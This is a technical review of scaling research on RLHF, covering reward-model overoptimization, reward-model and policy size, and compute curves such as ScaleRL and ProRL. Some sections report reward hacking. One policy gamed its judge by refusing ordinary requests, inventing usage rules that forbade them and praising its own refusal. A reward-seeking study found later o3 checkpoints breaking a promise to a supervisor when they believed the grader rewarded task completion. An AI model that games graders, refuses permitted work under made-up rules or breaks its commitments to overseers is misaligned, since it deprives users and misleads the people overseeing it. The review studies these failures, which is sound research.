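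Restarting each round from the original supervised policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover. This result doesn't directly test the log k formula, which assumes short successive steps from one policy to the next. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 PPO steps in every round, long enough for the policy to overoptimize before they switched to the new reward model.

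### When the gold model is wrong

All these results measure how well a small reward model imitates a larger one, but real labelers may prefer answers that only appear to meet their needs. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their setup leaves this out, since its gold score is correct by definition. They also note that proxy and gold models may share errors, which would make the simulation too optimistic. They didn't expect their policies to be able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so they advised caution in extrapolating the laws to stronger systems.

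By 2026, small policies could earn undeserved high scores from a gold model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller language models on its scores to act as judges, which then supplied the reward for GRPO. Policies trained with judges of 1.7B to 14B that gave a score immediately showed the familiar overoptimization. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold score dropped. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the drop, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

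With 4B and 8B judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, but not because the answers improved. One 8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent usage rules that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay on habits worth changing, it claimed that platform rules prohibited writing text. The researchers rewrote the gold model's instructions to guard against this trick, but it still worked. The policy also scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, which GPT-4.1 judges, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent.

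A gold score that never peaks can mean that the policy has learned to exploit the gold reward model too. The scaling laws fitted in simulation are stronger evidence that larger reward models delay overoptimization than they are evidence that any particular amount of training is safe.

### Later tests of the laws

The RL formula also fits results from methods that do not use policy gradients. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall as d increases more firmly than they support the logarithm in the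 RL law.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall in GRPO runs where GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded the policy on separate test questions to give a gold score. On medical questions, an 8B policy's gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

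The 4B and 1.7B policies also declined. Late in training, the average gap between the two judges was smaller for larger policies: 50 points at 1.7B, 47 at 4B and 40 at 8B on the medical questions. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between policy sizes, but they compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than equal steps.

Randomly ignoring 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step made the reward harder to exploit. On the science questions, this raised the 8B policy's gold score late in training by 6 to 7 points. Peak scores hardly changed, so the main benefit was a slower decline.

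Raychev and colleagues tested the widest range of generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict instead of computing a score. Their creative-writing experiments used online DPO and a 32B gold judge. Increasing the judge's size helped even when it was already larger than the policy. Across the grid of runs with judges that answered immediately, each doubling of judge size was associated with about 136 more Elo points, and each doubling of policy size with about 176. These figures describe a small set of runs and are not forecasts for new ones. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8B judge slightly outperformed the 14B.

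A judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how useful it was in training. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, yet judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one series, a reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss resist optimization equally well, but these results count against choosing a judge by such a measure.

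Larger policies also peaked earlier. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. A training length that suits a small policy may therefore be too long for a large one.

The gold judge answered immediately, so it may have favored policies trained by judges that did the same. A different 235B judge preferred the story from the immediate-answer runs in 42 of 80 pairs, close to an even split. In one of those runs, 94 percent of the policy's best-rated stories began with the same line.

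### Policies that follow the grader

A policy can overoptimize without any idea of how its answers are scored. It might, for instance, learn to skip difficult software tests simply because doing so has earned reward before. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) studies a different possibility, called reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behavior alone, because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

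Their method sets the grader's preferences against those of users or developers. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented articles and papers stating that the grader rewards one coding style while users or developers prefer another, and a second copy on documents stating the opposite. If the first copy uses the first style much more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader's preference. As a check, the team tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap between its two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

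The team then applied the method to checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The invented documents described a grader for verifiable-reward RL, not a reward model trained on human preferences. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

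The change extended to honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each checkpoint broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
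|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint could be more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it believed the grader wanted.

This is a single run with no gold score, so it doesn't show whether answers became worse or where the gold score would peak. But it suggests a risk that the fitted laws leave out. Gao and colleagues' coefficients describe policies that drift into a reward model's errors, and a policy that deliberately looks for what the grader rewards might find those errors sooner. A larger reward model would still make fewer mistakes, but good scores from it would be weaker evidence of how the policy behaves when it believes nobody is grading.

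## Enlarging each part of RLHF in turn

Separate studies of policy size and reward model size use different models, data and tests, so a developer can't use them to decide which part to enlarge first. In late 2024, Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models with one recipe, changing the number of prompts, the number of samples per prompt, the reward model or the policy while holding the rest fixed. They concluded that RLHF scales worse than pretraining and that larger policies gain less from RLHF.

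The reward model learned from correctness labels as well as preference pairs, and most of the tests have checkable answers, so the results are about learned rewards but only partly about human preferences.

Most runs started from GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model that the team had fine-tuned on example answers. In each round, the policy answered 1,024 prompts and the trainer made eight updates, each on 128 prompts. Drawing more samples per prompt added answers to each update but didn't change the number of updates. A run with 16 samples per prompt therefore generated and trained on 16 times as many answers as a run with one.

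### More samples and a larger reward model

The table shows PPO results for the 9B policy, in percent correct, on MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming tasks), GSM8K (school word problems), and MMLU (knowledge questions from many subjects).

| Reward model | Samples per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
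| None (before RL) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

With the 9B reward model, going from 4 to 16 samples per prompt added 0.7 points to the average. Switching to the 32B reward model at 4 samples added 1.2. Doing both added only 0.1 more. The largest improvements usually came between 1 and 4 samples, with smaller ones from 8 to 16, so the team recommends 4 or 8. On reasoning tests, the larger reward model helped consistently only with more than 2 samples.

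MMLU lowers the average gain, because RL hardly helps a policy recall facts and may make its recall worse. Without MMLU, the last setting in the table raises the average by 4.0 points instead of 2.9.

The larger reward model also added much less compute than the increase in samples. If the critic is as large as the policy, a 32B reward model raises the compute per answer token by roughly a quarter, since it only needs a forward pass over the answers. Going from 4 to 16 samples quadruples the compute. These figures exclude the compute used to train the reward model.

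Replacing PPO with GRPO made little difference to the average scores. The four matching GRPO averages ranged from 52.0 to 53.9. However, GRPO moved the policy farther from its starting point and made its answers longer. The table gives no margins of error, and differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. On a 500-question test, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, although comparing two models on the same questions is more precise.

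Later work with ordinary preference reward models also found a modest benefit from larger reward models. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train four policies of 7B to 32B against several published reward models. Two reward model families came in two sizes, 7B and 20B in one and 8B and 27B in the other. Policies trained against the larger version had a higher average score over 20 benchmarks in seven of eight comparisons, and the mean change was 0.5 points.

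### The exception for chat

On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of how well answers match human preferences, policies trained with the 9B reward model were clearly better than those trained with the 32B one. Scores also dropped significantly with 16 samples per prompt. Hou and colleagues left out AlignBench's math and reasoning questions, so this is their most direct test of preference RLHF. They suggest that the larger reward model fitted noise in the preference data.

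*WorldPM* offers some support. Its larger preference models were better at identifying deceptive answers and judging questions with definite answers, but showed no such trend on subjective preferences. If raters disagree about taste, a larger model can't learn a single right answer from them.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, however, found that the largest of its preference reward models, which ranged from 7B to 72B, gave the best score on the ArenaHard chat test after a correction for style. With the 7B reward model, the policy earned higher rewards by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard score fell substantially once the correction removed the advantage of length. The 72B reward model kept answer lengths much more stable. It also raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by about 3 points over the 7B model, while coding scores differed by less than 1 point.

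The smaller reward model also made training less stable. In early experiments, the team needed a KL penalty, a different way of averaging the loss, and bounded rewards to extend stable training from 350 to 950 steps. Training with the 72B reward model required none of these. The AlignBench result is therefore a reason to test a larger reward model on chat before adopting it, but weak evidence that smaller ones are better. NVIDIA has since used a still larger model for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a 235B model that reasons about two answers before scoring them.

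### More prompts

Hou and colleagues also collected more than 200,000 training prompts and tracked the policy as PPO trained it on them. One pass over 200,000 prompts takes about 1,560 updates. The reward rose steadily, but scores on MATH, LiveCodeBench and most other reasoning tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed.

The policy's reward model score kept rising after its test scores had mostly stopped improving. This resembles the early part of overoptimization, before quality falls. But the experiment can't separate the effect of new prompts from that of more updates, because each additional batch of prompts also meant more updates.

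### Better data for the reward model

More data helped the reward model more reliably than it helped the policy. The team compared two ways of collecting this data, using 11,000 math questions with solutions labeled right or wrong. In one series, they kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the share of questions from one eighth to all of them. They then tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 4 or 64 answers to each of 500 MATH problems.

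A training set of a given size produces a better reward model when it has more questions and fewer solutions per question. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each work better than 1,375 questions with 40 each, though both sets contain 55,000 solutions. With 40 solutions per question, accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions. That number varied only eightfold, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that returns to preference comparisons diminish fast over much wider ranges.

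Labeling the steps of a solution as well as its final answer also helped, but mainly in math, the subject with step labels. To label a step without human effort, the team had a model finish the solution from that point several times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Reward models trained on these labels chose better MATH answers at every size tested. On GPQA (science) and LiveCodeBench (code), which had no step labels, the 9B reward model did better on code and worse on science, while the 32B model did the reverse. Because these results were inconsistent, the team did not train policies with these reward models.

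### Why PPO trails best-of-n

Accuracy on four reasoning tests rose much more when the reward model picked the best of N answers from the untrained policy than when PPO trained the policy with N samples per prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PPO because best-of-16 generates 16 answers to every test question, while the PPO policy generates one.

Still, the gap narrows down what limits PPO. Before PPO training, the policy could already produce many better answers and the reward model could identify them, so neither a lack of good answers nor a useless reward model explains PPO's small gains. PPO has to train the policy on one set of prompts so that it answers new questions better, and much of the benefit is apparently lost in that step.

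The reward model may also become less reliable during PPO. Best-of-16 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the starting policy, and its answers still come from that policy, so they resemble the reward model's training data. PPO can move the policy much farther from its starting point. Hou and colleagues name both inaccurate rewards and the optimization method as possible causes, but their experiments don't separate the two.

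### Do larger policies really gain less?

The most discouraging result is that larger policies gained less from RLHF. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 points for the 200B policy. The team calls this inverse scaling, although that term usually describes larger models performing worse, and the 200B policy still improved.

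A larger policy can gain fewer percentage points from RL than a smaller one, even when RL removes the same share of errors from both, because it starts with fewer errors. If RL removes 10 percent of every policy's errors, a small policy that starts at 30 percent correct gains 7 points and reaches 37 percent, while a large one that starts at 80 percent gains 2 points and reaches 82 percent.

The 9B policy in the study started at an average of 32.3 percent on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5 percent of its errors. The 200B policy's gain of 1.9 points would be the same share only if it had started at about 71 percent, which is implausibly high for late 2024. *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.6 percent on a sample of MATH and 53.6 percent on GPQA. A policy with those scores would also have needed 82 percent on LiveCodeBench to average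 71 percent, and the 9B policy scored 21 there. Less room for improvement therefore probably explains only part of the decline in gains, unless the errors left in a large policy are also harder to remove.

Dou and colleagues provide a better test of the argument because they report starting scores. They trained 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 policies, which started at average scores of 54.95 and 64.49 percent. The last two columns give the share of errors that PPO removed.

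| Reward model | Gain in points, 7B policy | Gain in points, 32B policy | Errors removed, 7B policy | Errors removed, 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0% | −0.6% |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| WorldPM-72B | 3.9 | 2.7 | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| POLAR-1.8B | 5.4 | 4.1 | 12.0% | 11.4% |
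| POLAR-7B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 13.2% | 16.8% |

The first five are ordinary preference reward models. The POLAR models, which the team developed, score an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which gives them more information. With six of the seven reward models, the larger policy gained fewer points, as in the 2024 study. But the shares of errors removed were close, and with POLAR-7B the larger policy came out ahead. The larger policy is less than 5 times the size of the smaller one, compared with 22 times in the earlier study, so a decline could still appear over a wider range of sizes.

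*Nemotron-Cascade* trained 8B and 14B policies against the same 72B preference reward model, with mixed results. On a version of LiveCodeBench, the 8B policy gained 10.7 points and the 14B gained 9.1, cutting each one's errors by about 27 percent. On the 2025 AIME, they gained 3.5 and 0.7 points, cutting their errors by 12 and 4 percent. The AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the two gains differ by less than one problem.

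Older experiments also gave conflicting results. Gao and colleagues' larger policy gained less from RLHF than their smaller one, while Anthropic's seven assistants gained a similar number of Elo points at every size, perhaps partly because Elo scores, unlike percentages, aren't capped at 100.

### Can a fixed reward model hold back a larger policy?

A larger policy may need a better reward model to improve. Its answers contain fewer obvious mistakes, so the reward model has to tell good answers from slightly better ones. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, as do the reward model's independent errors. The correlation between reward and true quality is then 0.71. If a stronger policy's answers vary half as much in quality and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.45.

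Hou and colleagues used GRPO's reward normalization in their PPO runs too, so small score differences that were mostly error counted as much as large ones. Without such normalization, close scores slow training instead. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model gave a 2.8B policy's answers nearly equal scores and trained it worse than less accurate reward models did. A reward model that works well for a small policy may therefore train a large one slowly or unreliably.

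Some evidence fits this account. Replacing POLAR-1.8B with POLAR-7B added 0.6 points for the 7B policy and 1.9 for the 32B policy, as one would expect if the weaker reward model had limited the larger policy. But the larger InternLM2 and Skywork reward models helped the 32B policy slightly less than the 7B one. In the 2024 study, larger policies also gained less when the reward model had 200B parameters, as many as the largest policy.

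A reward model can improve a policy much larger than itself. POLAR-1.8B raised the 32B policy's average by 4.1 points, and Skywork-Reward-8B, which uses no reference answer, raised it by 1.6. In the online DPO experiments of Raychev and colleagues, an 8B policy peaked 248 Elo points above a 4B policy when both were trained with a 4B judge. That gap is in final quality, so it includes the larger policy's advantage before training. A 4B policy trained with a 14B judge came within 17 points of the 8B policy's peak, so in that setting a larger judge could nearly make up for halving the policy's size.

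### Noise, decoding and the recipe

Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model add enough noise to stop RLHF from scaling. Researchers have tested the effect of noise by corrupting a known share of the labels in tasks with checked answers, with conflicting results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced up to 30 percent of correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer and found little loss in most settings. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20 to 30 percent and no level of noise that was safe. The improved algorithms it tested still trailed plain GRPO on clean data by 3.1 to 7.3 percent when half their labels were wrong.

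Neither result transfers directly to preference RLHF. A wrong label affects one prompt, but a reward model that overrates long answers does so on nearly every prompt, and the policy can learn to exploit this error. The same error rate may therefore harm training more when the reward comes from a learned model.

The team measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. This could also have hidden some of the gains. Suppose a model's greedy answer to a question is right, but only 60 percent of its sampled answers are. If RL raises that share to 90 percent, the sampled score improves by 30 points and the greedy score doesn't change. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) gives this as a reason to use greedy decoding, since merely making a model more confident can't raise the greedy score.

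How much the choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters depends on the model. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), which used checked answers, average greedy and sampled scores differed by at most 1.7 points for one model family and by 12 to 18 points for another, which tended to repeat itself endlessly under greedy decoding. Sampling can also distort results. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that at temperatures above 1, where sampling is more random, the untrained model's accuracy dropped while the RL-trained model's stayed fairly stable, so measuring at those temperatures would exaggerate the benefit of RL.

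Greedy decoding is unlikely to be the main reason for the small gains, because *T1* also used it and reported much larger gains. *T1* has the same first author as the 2024 study and cites that study as evidence that the older methods don't scale. It replaced the learned reward with a check for correct answers and drew 64 samples per prompt at a high temperature. Before RL, it also trained the policies on long solutions that include mistakes and corrections. RL then raised a 32B policy from 83.4 to 92.4 percent on a sample of MATH, and a 14B policy from 77.2 to 87.4 percent.

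Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.9 to 1.2 increased the 14B policy's MATH score from 78.2 to 86.4 percent, a larger gain than any on MATH in the 2024 table. The plateau at 4 to 8 samples may therefore reflect the 2024 study's settings more than a general limit of policy gradients. But the reward also changed, so these results don't show that preference RLHF would scale equally well with the same improvements.

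The 2024 study also kept its training strategy fixed as the policy grew from 9B to 200B, and settings that work for a small policy may be wrong for a large one. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a prompt-selection method developed on a small model also helped a larger one, but did not establish how other settings should change with size. Until someone tunes the recipe separately at each size, the drop from 4.4 to 1.9 points describes one lab's recipe and can't serve as a scaling law for RLHF.

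## How performance grows with RL training compute

In 2024 experiments by Hou and colleagues, test scores improved quickly and then barely changed as PPO continued. A developer watching such a run has to judge whether it is near its limit and whether another recipe would get further with the same compute. Khatri and colleagues proposed a formula for judging both from the early part of a run. Their study and most later tests of the formula used tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about preference RLHF.

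### A curve that levels off

The formula gives the pass rate R after an amount of compute C:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start of training. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches, so A − R_0 is the whole gain that the recipe can deliver. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

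Suppose a policy starts at 30 percent, its asymptote is 60 percent and C_mid is 2,500 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Share of the gain, B = 2 | Pass rate, B = 2 | Share of the gain, B = 1 | Pass rate, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 20% | 36.0% | 33% | 40.0% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 45.0% | 50% | 45.0% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 54.0% | 67% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 58.2% | 80% | 54.0% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 59.5% | 89% | 56.7% |

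With B = 2, doubling the compute from 2,500 to 5,000 GPU-hours adds 9 points, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 adds only 1.3. The run with B = 1 scores higher before C_mid and lower afterward. When Khatri and colleagues trained one policy on math and code together, B was 2.05 for math and 1.09 for code, so the code score approached its asymptote much more slowly.

Well past C_mid, the remaining distance to A shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), as in the power laws of pretraining. With B = 2, each doubling of compute removes about three quarters of that distance. Khatri and colleagues also fitted an ordinary power law, but its asymptote depended heavily on which part of the data they included. For their longest run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 percent. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74 percent.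 The sigmoid predicted 64.5 percent for both ranges, and the run leveled off near 65 percent.

### Forecasting a run from its first half

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most runs used about 53,000 math problems to train an 8B model that the team had first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. Each update normally used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts. Runs with more compute made more passes over the same problems.

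The team first changed one design choice at a time in runs of roughly 4,000 GPU-hours. It combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted one component at a time to its original setting in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest runs took 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

To fit a curve, the researchers tried many combinations of A and C_mid, found the best B for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass over the problems, because the pass rate rises almost linearly at first and follows the sigmoid only later. For stable runs, it mattered little where the fit started. In the longest run, A stayed between 64.5 and 65.5 percent across four fitting ranges.

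The forecasts were tested by fitting a curve to the first half of each run and comparing it with the second half. The fit used the first 8,000 hours of the 16,000-hour runs and the first 50,000 hours of the longest run, where the curve correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 hours, or 7,400 updates.

This forecast is a less demanding test than the size of the run suggests, because the pass rate had little left to gain. With the fitted values for the longest run (B = 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours), the policy had already made 93 percent of its achievable gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, and doubling the compute would bring it to 98 percent. Predicting the final pass rate from the first 10,000 GPU-hours would have been much harder, because the policy hadn't yet made half of its gain.

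To measure random variation, the team ran ScaleRL three times. The fitted A varied by at most 1.5 percentage points, so they treat differences below 2 points as noise. Three runs give only a rough estimate, which may be too small for less stable recipes.

### What raised the asymptote

Larger batches and longer answers raised the asymptote but slowed early improvement. The table gives the fitted values for ScaleRL with different batch sizes and limits on answer length.

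| Rollouts per update | Limit on answer length | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 14,000 tokens | 60.5% | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 768 | 14,000 tokens | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 14,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 768 | 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |

The difference between 512 and 768 rollouts is within the margin of error. Increasing the batch to 2,048 rollouts raised A by 3.5 points but more than quadrupled C_mid. A larger batch makes each update less noisy but allows fewer updates for the same compute. Longer answers also take more compute, but they let the policy work through problems that need more reasoning.

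A recipe that leads early can therefore fall behind as compute grows. Suppose the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 rollouts both start at a pass rate of 35 percent. On the fitted curves, the smaller batch leads by 14 percentage points at 4,000 GPU-hours and by 6 points at 16,000. The larger batch overtakes it at about 34,000 GPU-hours and is almost 3 points ahead at 100,000. Researchers who stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours would favor the smaller batch unless they compared asymptotes as well as scores.

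In the first set of experiments, doing the final layer's calculations in 32-bit precision raised the fitted asymptote from 52 to 61 percent. RL systems often use one program to generate answers and another to update the policy, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort it.

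The loss function, which turns advantages into weight changes, also affected the asymptote. The baseline used the DAPO loss, which ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction the update favors. Khatri and colleagues obtained a much higher asymptote with CISPO, which limits the influence of such a token but still learns from it. With the DAPO loss, the asymptote also depended on the clipping threshold, while CISPO gave similar results over a wide range of thresholds.

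Both effects nearly vanished in the full ScaleRL recipe, where removing either 32-bit precision or CISPO left the asymptote within the 2-point margin. The main difference was in efficiency, as B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. The other components may have already prevented the instability that these two changes correct. The early estimates of A were also less certain because they came from short runs and the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The researchers kept both changes because they can matter in other settings. For example, higher precision still helped a larger model trained with the full recipe.

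Most other choices mainly changed how fast a run approached its asymptote. These included how the loss averages over tokens and answers, how the algorithm normalizes advantages, and whether it penalizes long answers. Generating new answers while updating the policy greatly improved efficiency by cutting idle time. The paper is inconsistent about whether this also raised the asymptote. Its abstract presents the change as mainly an efficiency gain, but an appendix lists it among the few that moved the asymptote.

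The curve describes only runs that remain stable. Khatri and colleagues found that training often broke down when 10 to 15 percent of answers hit the length limit, and their GRPO comparison run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also fits sigmoids to most of its RL runs. For runs too unstable to fit, it uses the highest observed score as the performance limit instead of predicting one.

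### Straight lines in log compute

Many runs end before the curve visibly levels off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler log-linear formula:

R = R_0 + k · log(C/C_ref)

Here k is the gain per unit of log compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

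The middle of a sigmoid looks much like this line. If q is the share of the achievable gain that the policy has made, the sigmoid's slope against log compute is (A − R_0) · B · q(1 − q). The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 50 percent, 0.21 when q is 30 or 70 percent, and only 0.05 when q is 95 percent. A run that covers only the middle of the curve therefore shows little about where it will level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses the log-linear formula because its chess runs were too short to determine A. It also warns that measurements taken very early or close to saturation make the slope look too small.

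Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base using GRPO with checkable rewards. They trained one on 48,000 math problems and the other on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 updates, then continued training through update 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fitted curves were often almost indistinguishable over those first 200 updates.

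After that, which formula fit better depended on the run. The policy trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line. The one that also trained on code leveled off on tests of math and planning, as the sigmoid predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts for math and for the average of all the tests remained fairly accurate up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

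The straight line has to fail eventually because a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent. On the 2024 AIME, the line for the math-and-code run rises by 6.6 points with every doubling of compute and would reach 100 percent at about 1.3 million GPU-hours. It also predicts negative scores below about 35 GPU-hours. The formula is useful only within a limited range of compute, and a good fit there is no evidence that the gains will continue.

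A sigmoid fit avoids predicting impossible scores, but a short run may barely constrain its asymptote. For the math-only policy, the fitted asymptote on the MATH500 test was 100 percent, the highest value the researchers allowed. For the policy that also trained on code, it was 90.4 percent. On LiveCodeBench, the second policy's asymptote was 48.5 percent when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when they measured the same run in updates. The policy had already scored 36.7 percent at update 200, so the GPU-hours fit implied that it could gain about 12 more points, while the updates fit implied only about 1.

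The same paper offers a theoretical argument that helps explain why both formulas fit well. In its simplified model, the policy chooses from a fixed set of solution strategies, and RL makes it choose valid ones more often. If there is a single training prompt and the policy's skill at carrying out each strategy no longer changes, both formulas approximate the resulting curve over a limited range of compute. The possible error grows roughly with the square of the range's width, so the argument doesn't support extending either curve far beyond the data.

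### Prolonged training

In their work on prolonged RL (ProRL), NVIDIA researchers instead intervened in long runs whenever progress stalled. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), they trained a 1.5B model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks in math, code, science, logic and instruction following. Programs scored the answers, with partial credit for some tasks.

The researchers kept a small KL penalty, but as the policy improved and moved farther from its frozen reference copy, the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and the policy changed less. They therefore replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the policy and cleared the optimizer's stored statistics. In the first stage of training, scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply when training continued with the same settings. After a reset, validation scores rose again with otherwise unchanged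 settings.

In later stages, the team changed several things at once. They added instruction-following tasks, penalized answers that didn't end properly, doubled the samples per prompt from 16 to 32, and finally allowed longer answers. The run shows that a stalled policy can improve further, but not which change was responsible. The later stages also don't form a single scaling curve, because the formula of Khatri and colleagues assumes that the recipe and training data stay the same.

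The report gives average gains of 14.7 percent on math, 13.9 percent on coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Part of the logic gain came from learning the required format. The original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker, which lowered its scores even on simple arithmetic.

ProRL also reached a plateau, after 3,000 updates. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that policy. Its math scores stayed flat and then declined with 16 samples per prompt, but began rising again with 512. The plateau therefore reflected the training settings rather than the limit of what a 1.5B model could learn.

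Reference resets have also helped in preference RLHF, though for a different reason. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that they worked better than a weaker KL penalty from the start. The paper also compared resets with a gradually weakening penalty. It attributes the advantage of resets to keeping the policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately. With a 1B summarization policy, waiting longer between resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence.

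The sigmoid can't show overoptimization in preference RLHF, because it never turns downward. A sigmoid fitted to reward-model scores could accurately predict rising scores while the answers got worse.

### Limits that changed with the recipe

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to small-scale RL, argues that a plateau usually means training has succeeded. In this view, RL mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, so the gains end once it does them consistently. The guide distinguishes this from a collapse, in which all the answers to a prompt start receiving the same reward early in training. At a plateau, the rewards for a prompt's answers still vary, but their average has stopped rising.

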